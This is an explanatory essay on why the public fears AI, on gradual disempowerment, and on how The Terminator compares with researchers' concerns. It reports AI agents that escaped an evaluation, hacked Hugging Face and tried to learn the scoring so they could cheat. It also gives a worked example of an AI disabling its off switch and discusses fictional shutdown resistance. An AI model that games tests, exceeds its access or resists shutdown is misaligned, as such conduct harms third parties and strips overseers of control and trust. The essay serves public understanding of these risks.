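But people also thought a robot was the greater threat to their economic future. The Rotterdam School of Management, where Fuchs used to work, says this is because people realise that the gap between their abilities and the robot's might be permanent. A translator who loses her job to a better translator can improve and apply elsewhere. If she loses it to software that gets better every few months, she may never catch up, however much she practises, and other employers can buy the same software.

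This counts against the idea that AI frightens workers mainly by making them feel inferior. But the experiments date from before ChatGPT, and people may take it more personally when a program writes or reasons better than they do. Granulo and colleagues recommend retraining people in skills that are hard to automate, which would address the economic fear. That advice is difficult to follow because nobody knows which skills will still be hard to automate when the training ends.

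The effect of AI on income also helps explain why some people welcome the same advances. In Pew's February survey, 38% of employed Americans used chatbots for tasks at work. An accountant who can serve twice as many clients with AI may be delighted by a better model, at least until it lets her clients do the work themselves. Edward Lim, who runs a start-up programme in Vietnam, told Cave that people there are mostly excited about AI, and that Vietnamese workers can still compete with AI agents on cost. He thought concern was growing in Singapore as news of rogue agents spread. These are one man's impressions, but they show how people in one labour market can see an opportunity in technology that people elsewhere see as competition.

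Fear for jobs doesn't seem to drive the overall level of concern. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by seven points between 2024 and 2026, while the share who were mainly concerned about AI rose by only one. Some of the people who became pessimistic about jobs may already have been concerned about AI. In South Korea, many people expect job losses, but relatively few are mainly concerned about AI.

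### Jobs that seem to need a human

AI may also disturb people by taking over roles they think only a human should have. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues found that this fear tended to decrease slightly as AI became more like us, although one might expect it to grow.

Dong and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated how much each job required eight traits, including warmth, fairness, competence and imagination, and how much AI could have those traits "at its full potential". They also rated their fear of AI in each job from 0 to 100. For each person and job, the researchers counted the traits for which AI's rated potential met or exceeded the job's requirement. Fear was about one point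 lower for each additional trait that did.

People who thought AI could be fair enough to be a judge were a little less afraid of AI judges. If that relationship is causal, progress might reassure people who notice AI gaining the traits they care about. A better score on programming tasks would probably do little to reassure someone who wants a care worker to be kind.

The number of matches explained only 0.4% of the variation in fear among individual answers. It explained 40% when Dong and colleagues averaged the answers for each job in each country, because averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. That figure fell to 15% once they accounted for some jobs causing more fear than others almost everywhere.

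AI judges were the most feared or second most feared in all 20 countries, and people feared them much more than the missing traits would predict. Slovic's account may help explain this. An AI judge can send people to prison whether or not they agreed to be judged by AI, while a reader who dislikes an AI journalist can stop reading.

Americans have quickly come to see AI as warmer and more human-like. Cheng (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over 12 months, and found that the human-likeness they implied rose by 34% and the warmth by 41%. This shift should have reduced fear somewhat if Dong and colleagues are right, but concern in Pew's surveys barely changed between the summers of 2023 and 2024. Seeing AI as more human evidently isn't enough to make the public less worried overall.

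### Distrust of those who control AI

How people react to AI progress can also depend on whether they trust the people in charge of it. Someone who distrusts them can fear a more capable model because it gives them a more powerful tool to misuse, while someone who trusts them can welcome the same model.

Americans trust themselves with technology much more than they trust their leaders. In YouGov's survey, 90% trusted themselves at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, 57% trusted individual people in general, and 22% trusted politicians. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use it responsibly.

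People who already fear AI may judge its regulators more harshly, so low trust alone doesn't prove that distrust causes fear. Changes in opinion within each party are better evidence. Democrats used to have more confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, but by February 2026, with Donald Trump in the White House, they had less. Consistent with this shift, concern about AI rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans between 2023 and 2026.

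People may instead have copied the attitudes of politicians they like, without thinking much about regulation. Either way, much of the change in their concern seems to have come from politics rather than from what AI could do.

Trust might also help explain differences between countries. Pablo Diego-Rosell of Gallup told Cave that people in the "worried West" tend to think AI may be good for individuals but is less likely to be good for their country. That would make sense if they trust themselves, but not their institutions, with AI. Husan Chahal, who studies AI risk at the National Bureau of Asian Research, pointed out that many Asian governments present AI mainly as a way to develop their economies. People who believe their governments have reason to be hopeful about new models.

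### Using AI and understanding it

If people fear AI because it is unfamiliar, using it should reassure them. In almost every country in Gallup's survey, the heaviest users were the least anxious. In the American figures Cave reports, daily users were also the least worried, at 68%, but people who used AI less than daily were more worried (80%) than those who had never used it (74%).

The American sample may have included only about 230 daily AI users, since Gallup interviewed at least 1,000 people in each country and 23% of Americans used AI every day. With so few, the six-point difference between them and people who had never used AI could be due to chance. The 12-point difference between daily and less frequent users is less likely to be.

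Self-selection could still explain this pattern. People who like AI are more likely to use it every day, and those who find it disappointing or alarming may use it only when they must. Infrequent users would then include many people who had tried AI and disliked it, which would explain why they worry more than people who have never used it.

In Pew's surveys, Americans' use of chatbots has grown a great deal but their concern about AI has not fallen, which seems at first to refute the idea that use reassures people. The share of Americans who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, and the share who use any chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Pew changed the wording of both questions in 2026, so the exact increases are uncertain.

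Using AI could affect how much people worry even if overall concern stays flat. Suppose use caused all of the differences Gallup found. People who started using AI occasionally would become six points more likely to worry, and people who started using it daily would become six points less likely to. In Pew's February survey, 24% of adults used chatbots daily and 25% used them less often, so the two effects would almost cancel out and the national figure would hardly move.

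The idea fits young adults less well. They are heavy users of AI, yet 48% of adults under 30 expect it to affect society negatively, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. They have also become more concerned in recent years. Heavy use has not reassured them as a group, though it may have kept some of them from worrying even more. Researchers could test the idea properly by giving AI tools to randomly chosen people for several months and comparing their fears with those of people who didn't get the tools.

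Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested people's factual knowledge of AI and asked about their willingness to use it. Across seven studies, people who knew less were generally more willing. This result is counterintuitive, and all 36 executives they surveyed at an insurance company would have aimed AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

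In one study, 234 students took a 25-question test and then rated how much they would let AI help with four writing assignments, from not using it to handing in its text unchanged. Students who answered ten more questions correctly tended to be about half a point less willing to use AI, on a five-point scale.

Tully and colleagues attribute the difference to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a program can write a love poem may be awed by it, while someone who knows that the program has learned patterns from many texts is less amazed. In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe. They were also more afraid of its impact on humanity and thought it less capable. In another study, the pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, and people who knew more were keener to use AI.

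Knowing little about AI can therefore make people both more attracted to it and more afraid of it. The same advance may frighten and encourage one person at once, so the public can't be divided neatly into enthusiasts and worriers. The results also fit Pew's finding that AI experts are less worried than the public. But according to Tully and colleagues, explaining AI could reduce its appeal.

The link between knowledge and willingness may be narrower than they suggest. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed their data on how often 401 people had used five kinds of AI tools. For tools other than writing assistants, such as image generators and health apps, a one-standard-deviation increase in knowledge was associated with about a third lower odds of having tried a given tool. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was weak and statistically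 significant only with some choices of control variables. That weak link fits poorly with the theory about magic, since a program that writes like a person should seem especially magical. The reanalysis doesn't affect the separate finding that people who know less are more afraid.

All these results are correlations. People who find AI creepy might avoid using it and reading about it, so their fear could cause their ignorance rather than result from it.

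### Getting used to each step

Habituation means that people react less to something the more often they encounter it. If it applies to AI, each small improvement could become normal before anyone objects to it, and years of gradual change might cause less alarm than the same change overnight.

Dong and colleagues begin their paper by observing that warehouse robots and automated customer service voices no longer make people think of a technological nightmare, and that people now fear AI in jobs it has yet to take over. This sounds right, but their survey can't confirm it because they questioned each person only once.

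Attitudes to older technologies give some indirect support. In YouGov's survey, 77% of Americans thought computers had been good for society, compared with 65% for the internet and 29% for AI. But the survey doesn't show whether people disliked computers at first or liked them from the start. Social media has also been part of daily life for many years, yet 53% thought it had harmed society, compared with 43% for AI. Living with a technology isn't enough to make people like it, and long experience can give them more to complain about.

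Americans still seem to have been noticing AI's progress after 2023, when their concern about it stopped rising. In Pew's February survey, 63% thought that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. The rapid change in people's metaphors for AI also suggests that they were paying attention. Concern may have stopped rising because people got used to chatbots that write essays while starting to worry about agents that hack into companies.

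People may still habituate in a more limited way, accepting each new product as it comes while objecting to the pace of AI in general. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people for years about particular abilities, such as diagnosing an illness, from when those abilities are new until they are ordinary. Annenberg questioned mostly the same people twice, but only a few months apart and about AI's overall effects.

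### The jump, the plateau and the differences between countries

Dread and unfamiliarity fit the 2023 jump in concern better than extrapolation does. Concern rose sharply in less than a year, but METR's trend had no comparable break, and GPT-4, released during the jump, could manage only very short programming tasks. But many more people suddenly encountered AI that wrote fluent prose, and could imagine what might come next. Many would have thought about their jobs as well, so we can't tell from the timing how much of the concern was dread and how much was fear of losing income.

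Much of the plateau in the total after 2023 comes from opposite changes in different groups. Distrust of the government explains the split between Democrats and Republicans well, but it doesn't obviously explain the growing concern among young adults, who may have more reason to worry about starting a career. Dread could also have helped to keep the total steady. Someone who already feared in 2023 that AI might destroy humanity could become more afraid when a better model came out and still give Pew the same answer.

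No explanation fits the differences between countries well. Exponential growth bias seems too widespread to be the cause. Dong and colleagues' account of missing human traits holds in most of their 20 countries, but not in China, Japan and Turkey, the three where people were least afraid. They also checked national income, religiosity, the rule of law and several other characteristics, and found none significantly related to fear of AI in any of the six jobs. The ranking of countries also depends on the question asked. India, Saudi Arabia and the United States were among the most fearful countries in Dong and colleagues' survey, while the most concerned countries in Gallup's were mostly Western.

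Tully and colleagues found that people were more receptive to AI in countries with lower AI literacy, even after allowing for income, education and life expectancy. But they measured a country's literacy by combining indicators such as AI job titles, online programming activity and courses taken. These show how much AI talent a country has, and its ordinary citizens may still know nothing about AI. What people hear about AI from their governments, employers and media could plausibly explain the remaining differences. Chahal's remark about Asian governments suggests this, but it is an expert's opinion and not a measurement.

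## Is gradual progress safer than a sudden jump?

Steady progress in AI may be easier to live with but harder to stop if people get used to each small advance. Some people find this comforting because it leaves time to correct mistakes, while others fear that no single step may ever seem bad enough to refuse. They disagree more about whether people will still be able to change course once they see where AI is heading than about how fast it advances.

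### The case for comfort

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a capable person can, is better than a sudden one. It says a gradual transition lets people experience the benefits and drawbacks firsthand, gives governments time to write rules, and lets the public work out what it wants while the stakes are relatively low.

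OpenAI calls its practice iterative deployment. It releases a model, watches what goes wrong, and uses what it learns to make the next model safer. The company's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why by comparing two scenarios. If AGI came in a single leap, developers could only practice for it by treating today's models as much more dangerous than they seem. If AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, the best way to prepare for the next system is to learn from experience with the current one.

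Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice once in a thousand answers. A few weeks of ordinary use would probably reveal the fault, and finding it while the model only advises patients is much better than finding it once the model runs the hospital. But gradual progress helps only if the fault appears while the damage is still small, and if whoever notices it has the time and motive to fix it before the next model arrives.

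In 2019, OpenAI initially held back the full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. It now attributes that decision to the view that AGI would arrive in a single leap. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagrees. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that OpenAI was already deploying iteratively because it released GPT-2 in stages. If he is right, gradual release is compatible with great caution, and gradual progress is no reason to be less careful.

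Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, give a different reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that an invention changes society only when organisations adopt it, which usually takes much longer than inventing it. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to reorganise production around it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the "normal technology" view as the view that AI's effects will be profound, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt. On this view, even if the time horizon of AI models doubles in four months, their effect on hospitals or courts does not double as quickly.

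Past technologies also caused fears that now look exaggerated. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes how worries about novels, radio and smartphones followed a similar course. A new technology alarms the public, politicians ask researchers for answers, and the researchers start almost from scratch. Before they reach firm conclusions, attention shifts to a newer technology and the cycle begins again.

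Orben's account suggests that alarm is weak evidence of danger, since people become alarmed about nearly everything new. But it also suggests that good evidence tends to arrive too late to guide policy, which is bad news for anyone who expects rules to follow each advance in AI. Past fears may also seem more foolish than they were, because people can only look back on the ones they survived.

### How people could lose influence step by step

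*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI progress could stay gradual and still end in catastrophe. The paper says economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, but mostly because none of these systems can run without people. That dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

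The economy is the simplest case. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payment for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. People earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so companies profit by supplying those things. If AI does the work instead, workers no longer receive most of the money, and they lose influence as customers and bargaining power as employees.

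No one has to intend this. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers may outcompete one that waits for a manager to decide. Companies and students also have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon have, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes it look necessary to hand over more work to AI.

At first, people might grow richer. Kulveit and colleagues use the term *relative disempowerment* for a future in which people live well on dividends or state payments, while more and more of the economy serves purposes they did not choose. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities may become unaffordable. The paper also describes a scenario, inspired by economists' simulations, in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before AI can do every task. If wages followed that path, high pay in the early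 stages would be poor evidence that the transition was going well.

Culture depends on people too, though less obviously. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so the ones that badly harm a community tend to disappear when the community fails. This safeguard is weak, and harmful ideologies have often flourished despite it, but it limits the damage. AI can write and spread ideas that no person believes, which could remove that limit.

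In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a volatile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues consider the harm small, but they see Sydney as an early case of a cultural pattern that spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

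States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and avoid angering them, whereas one that lives on oil revenue can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have much the same effect as oil revenue. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders or side with protesters, but automated forces might do neither, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they start. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to recommend, draft and explain laws.

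Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, culture and the state can do harm as easily as good. A healthy state could repair the economy, and a healthy culture could restrain the state, but influence can also spread damage. The tobacco industry spent decades using its wealth to influence both governments and public attitudes. Repairing one system can also move the problem to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have money to spend again, but that money now comes from a state that no longer depends on them.

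Small losses can add up to a large one even if no single step seems worth fighting. If each of 100 handovers removed 2% of the influence people still had, they would end up with about 13% of what they started with. Nobody can measure influence this precisely, but the example illustrates why approving each step is different from approving the total loss. That loss may also be hard to reverse, because people would need money, public support or political power to regain their influence, and they would have been losing all three.

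Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a related danger in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Machine learning is good at improving whatever we can measure, but much of what people care about is hard to measure. For instance, an AI that helps the police reduce reported crime could succeed by discouraging victims from reporting it. Christiano feared that society would keep improving such figures even as they stopped reflecting what they were supposed to represent.

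Christiano's essay also warns, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, that training can produce "greedy" patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, come to dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns. Gradual and sudden failure are not strict alternatives, because years of sensible handovers could put AI in a position to cause a sudden disaster.

### Would people notice and stop it?

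Kulveit and colleagues accept that new technology has usually made people better off, but they think this was because the new machines still couldn't work without people. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to decide which sums to do, and AI may increasingly do both.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of human work to become supervising AI, so people would still be needed. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that supervise AI closely to lose to those that don't. Slow adoption would give people more time in either case, but it would not determine which prediction was right. We can't yet tell from experience either, because no modern economy has run with little human labour.

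People might also see their influence shrinking and organise to stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for leaving this out. He argues that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, and that they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

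Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Expectations of powerful AI could likewise start protests, new laws or conflicts long before the AI exists. The future could therefore take courses other than a steady decline, though not necessarily good ones, since he thinks those conflicts might cause the worst disruption.

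Americans' growing opposition to local data centres shows that resistance to AI is real. But Jedlička's criticism is too strong if it implies that Kulveit and colleagues forgot about resistance. They argue that people and institutions that resist will lose out to those that don't, and they cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who has argued that military and economic competition can constrain the overall outcome even when everyone is locally free to refuse.

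They also suggest ways to slow or prevent disempowerment, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets and taxing revenue from AI. They worry that the more such a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and that a country that adopts it alone may fall behind. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, though they believe it is still possible to intervene. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but he doesn't show that opposition would be strong enough to prevent it.

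### Warnings and corrections in 2026

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a partial test. The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation when they escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, carried out at OpenAI's invitation. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored so that they could cheat. This resembles the behaviour that concerns Christiano, in which systems pursue a measurable score at the expense of what it was meant to measure.

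Some of what happened is reassuring. The fault came to light before it caused a catastrophe, and outside experts investigated it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, which relays an article by the news agency. But OpenAI missed the attack at first, and the agents were strong enough to break into another company. Careful release to customers would not have prevented the attack, because it happened during a test.

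OpenAI changed course, at least for a while. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The Associated Press reported a wider pause in September, after further incidents. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

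On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him. Amodei also wanted independent auditors to examine companies' safety standards and wanted countries to cooperate on common rules. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this was too little. According to SMARTmania, he told Reuters that the companies exaggerate their need to coordinate, because any of them could stop on its own.

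The same article describes interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with current and former employees of AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. That may be a good reason to stay, but a company full of people with equally good reasons could still build something none of them wanted, which is the kind of outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear.

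Governments did not agree on a slowdown. Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* reports that President Trump still opposed one, despite the public's wishes, because he feared China. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen supported a more cautious approach to the most powerful models, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. She announced talks with leading AI companies and international work on testing and early warning. Trump's fear is an example of the competition between states that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which each government fears what it would lose by slowing down alone.

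The warnings of 2026 therefore led to real corrections, but the clearest were decisions that a company made and could later reverse. The attack on Hugging Face was an unusually clear warning, with a specific victim and date. No one investigates when a newspaper gives another desk's work to AI, or when a ministry lets AI draft another regulation. The response to the attack is better evidence that people can react to dramatic failures than that they would stop a gradual loss of influence.

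People will also have less time to react if progress speeds up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects evidence that AI is already contributing to AI research. In one comparison, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic's researchers estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, though the paper gives reasons to think this is an overestimate. This evidence weakens the assumption that people will keep having enough time between steps to learn from each one, though it doesn't prove that a sudden jump is coming.

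Christiano has become more worried about the near future. In 2019 he argued that sudden disempowerment was unlikely. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

### How AI researchers divide over the pace

AI researchers disagree about whether progress should be faster or slower. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the latest results. The researchers answered in December 2024, long before the attack on Hugging Face.

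Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports which global pace of development over the next five years would make the surveyed researchers most optimistic. Faster and slower progress each got 34%, and 29% chose the current pace. The share who wanted much slower progress had risen from 5% to 9% since the 2023 survey. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reports that in the 2023 survey, 15.6% wanted much faster progress, about three times as many as wanted it much slower.

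People can want faster progress without thinking AI is safe. The median researcher in the 2024 survey put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, double the 2023 figure. The average was 18%, because some gave very high estimates. Since 72% wanted more research on AI safety, many of those who favoured the current pace or a faster one must have wanted it too. They may have thought safety research could keep up.

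Over the next 30 years, 83% of the researchers thought that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. For large-scale manipulation of public opinion, 77% thought the same, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. False information and manipulation can build up gradually, but these answers don't show that the researchers accept the whole argument about gradual disempowerment.

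Only about one in ten of the researchers invited by AI Impacts responded, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for this kind of bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. But the 2024 sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, who are closest to the newest models, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looks for participants.

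Opinion may have shifted since the attack. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll by the publication Cybernews in which almost 40% of 103 AI researchers wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. This may be the same poll, with those who wanted to stop development included in the total. Either figure is higher than the 34% who preferred a slower pace in 2024, but the questions differ and 103 people are too few to establish a trend. Nearly half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

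## What story does The Terminator tell, and how well does it fit the real concerns?

After OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, some people began calling 22 July "Skynet Day", according to the Associated Press article *For some, so-called ‘Skynet Day’ came too close to sci-fi* (WTOP News, 2026). Skynet is the military AI that turns on humanity in *The Terminator*, the 1984 film that James Cameron directed and co-wrote. The film is closer to AI researchers' worries than many of its critics admit, but it could lead viewers to look for danger in the wrong places.

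### The plot

A Terminator, a robot with living tissue over a metal skeleton, travels from 2029 to Los Angeles in 1984 to kill a waitress named Sarah Connor. Her future son John will lead the human resistance against Skynet, the computer system that people trusted to run their defences. The resistance sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her. Reese explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side", decided in a microsecond to exterminate them, and started a nuclear war. Reese dies, but Sarah destroys the Terminator and survives, pregnant with John.

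*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) gives a fuller history. Skynet takes over American strategic defence on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware on 29 August. People panic and try to switch it off. Skynet attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States, and three billion people die. In this film a reprogrammed Terminator protects John and helps him and Sarah destroy the research that would have led to Skynet.

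The later films change when the war happens and which AI starts it. In *Terminator 3* (2003), the heroes have only delayed it, and *Terminator Salvation* (2009) takes place during the fighting. In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), Skynet is about to launch as an operating system that people are eager to install. *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) ignores all three. Skynet is never built, but another military AI, Legion, attacks humanity.

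### An older tradition

The story of machines that rebel is much older than the film. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", is about a factory that makes artificial workers. The robots take over human labour, people stop having children, and the robots then revolt and kill everyone except one builder. At the end, he sends two robots who have fallen in love into the world as a new Adam and Eve. In the play, robots therefore make human workers unnecessary and succeed humanity, as well as massacring people.

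In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship and speaks in a soothing voice. It reads two astronauts' lips as they discuss disconnecting it, then attacks the crew.

Fiction has friendly machines too. Astro Boy is the robot hero of a Japanese comic that ran from 1952 to 1968, and Data, an android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, wants to become more human. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent AIs called Minds govern a whole society. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 Royal Society report on workshops held with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, contrasts Britain's usual picture of an intelligent machine, the Terminator, with Japan's Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat.

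Films about hostile machines have a commercial advantage. The Royal Society points out that conflict holds an audience's attention, while a story about a perfect world is dull because nothing goes wrong. Studios also prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. They would probably keep making films about murderous AI even if the real risk were negligible, so neither the number of these films nor how silly they are is evidence of how large the risk is.

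### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) sorts what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear, based on 300 works of fiction and non-fiction.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: living much longer | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
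| Gratification: AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against humanity |

In Cave and Dihal's account, each hope turns into its matching fear when people lose control of the machines. An army of machines is attractive while it obeys its owners and terrifying once it stops. Skynet fits the last pair, because the United States builds it for protection against an enemy and it then attacks both sides.

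Obsolescence is a separate fear from an uprising because it can happen even if machines obey their owners. Software that translates exactly as its owner wants can still leave a translator without work or a sense of purpose. An off switch might prevent an uprising, but it would do little about obsolescence if everyone found the software too useful to switch off.

*The Terminator* is little help in deciding whether humans should welcome being replaced, because Skynet replaces people by killing them, which almost everyone would condemn, and offers nobody an easier life first. Someone could be horrified by the film and still think a gradual, peaceful takeover by machines would be fine. *R.U.R.* raises the question of gradual replacement more directly, because its humans become idle and childless before the robots attack.

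### Hatred and the off switch

People often object to the comparison on the grounds that real AI would have no reason to hate people. On a podcast in 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper complained that science fiction about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer skluug replies that Skynet doesn't hate anyone. In the first film it sees people as a threat, and in the second it fights back when people try to switch it off. According to the essay, the films illustrate instrumental convergence, one of the main ideas behind the fear of powerful AI.

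Instrumental convergence means that AIs with very different goals would have reasons to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on, because those things are useful for almost any goal. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make steel. It will make 1,000 tonnes if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off before it makes any, so its expected output is 800 tonnes. If it could disable the switch by making 50 fewer tonnes, its expected output would rise to 950, so disabling the switch would serve its goal.

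The calculation would be the same if the AI's goal were to cure patients or prove theorems. It doesn't require the AI to fear death or dislike its operators, who are simply an obstacle to getting more steel.

The argument doesn't show that every AI would resist. If tampering with the switch carried a 30% chance that the operators would notice and shut the AI down at once, the AI would expect only 665 tonnes, so it would do better to leave the switch alone. But its goal would be unchanged, so it might tamper later if it found a safer way. An AI that cared enough about following its operators' instructions would let them switch it off. The worry is that developers may not manage to build AI that reliably cares about this.

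The essay is right about hatred, but the first two films contain only part of the argument. Nobody in them explains what Skynet wants to achieve by surviving. It may value survival for its own sake, as an animal seems to, rather than as a means to something else. HAL, which skluug also uses, is a better example. It turns on the crew because it believes that disconnecting it would put its mission at risk.

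The attack on Hugging Face is a modest real example of harm as a means to an end. The agents' main goal was to find out how a test was scored, and they had no apparent grudge against anyone. However, they also weren't trying to avoid being switched off.

### Awakening, bodies, bombs and resistance

In *Terminator 2*, the disaster begins when Skynet becomes self-aware, 25 days after it goes online. The technical argument for worrying about AI doesn't depend on it becoming conscious. In skluug's summary, the argument needs only two claims, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals. To resist being switched off, an AI would need some representation of itself and its off switch, but a program could have that without being conscious, much as a satnav can represent a car's position without any awareness of it.

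Researchers also disagree about how quickly AI could become dangerous. The film resembles scenarios in which a single AI quickly becomes able to endanger humanity, which skluug associates with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Gradual disempowerment would instead involve many systems and no single decisive event.

The Terminators look human so that they can get close to their victims, but Skynet itself has no body. According to the Royal Society, fictional AI so often has a human form because people take themselves as the model of intelligence, they imagine machines doing human jobs, and films need actors. A real AI could do harm through computer networks, by paying or persuading people to act for it, or by controlling weapons that look nothing like a person.

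Someone watching for robots like the Terminator would overlook some of the AI that militaries already use, because it has no body. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the Lavender system ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says analysts examine possible targets independently.

Skynet can start a nuclear war because people put it in charge of strategic defence. The researchers' argument doesn't depend on anyone doing this, since an AI might gain military power by other means. Paul Christiano had warned that AI might seek influence, which a Vox article took to mean influence over people through persuasion. skluug relays Christiano's correction that controlling the military was a central example of what he meant.

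The decision to hand defence over to a machine is still one of the film's more realistic elements. In 2016, General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking American military officer, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", meaning machines that could make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on rules for them. Reynolds (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also quotes Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asking how the United States should respond if its competitors built Terminators that made faster decisions, even bad ones. A country could give up human control for fear of being too slow, even if nobody there wanted to.

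The human resistance is the least realistic of these elements if AI becomes far more capable than people. Such an AI would have little reason to start a war it might lose, or to give its enemies time to organise. skluug suggests that the film makes the fight roughly fair because there would be no story otherwise, and that the real danger might be "worse than Terminator". But a weaker AI might act too early and fail, and people could then learn from the attempt, as they did from the attack on Hugging Face.

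### The dispute over the comparison

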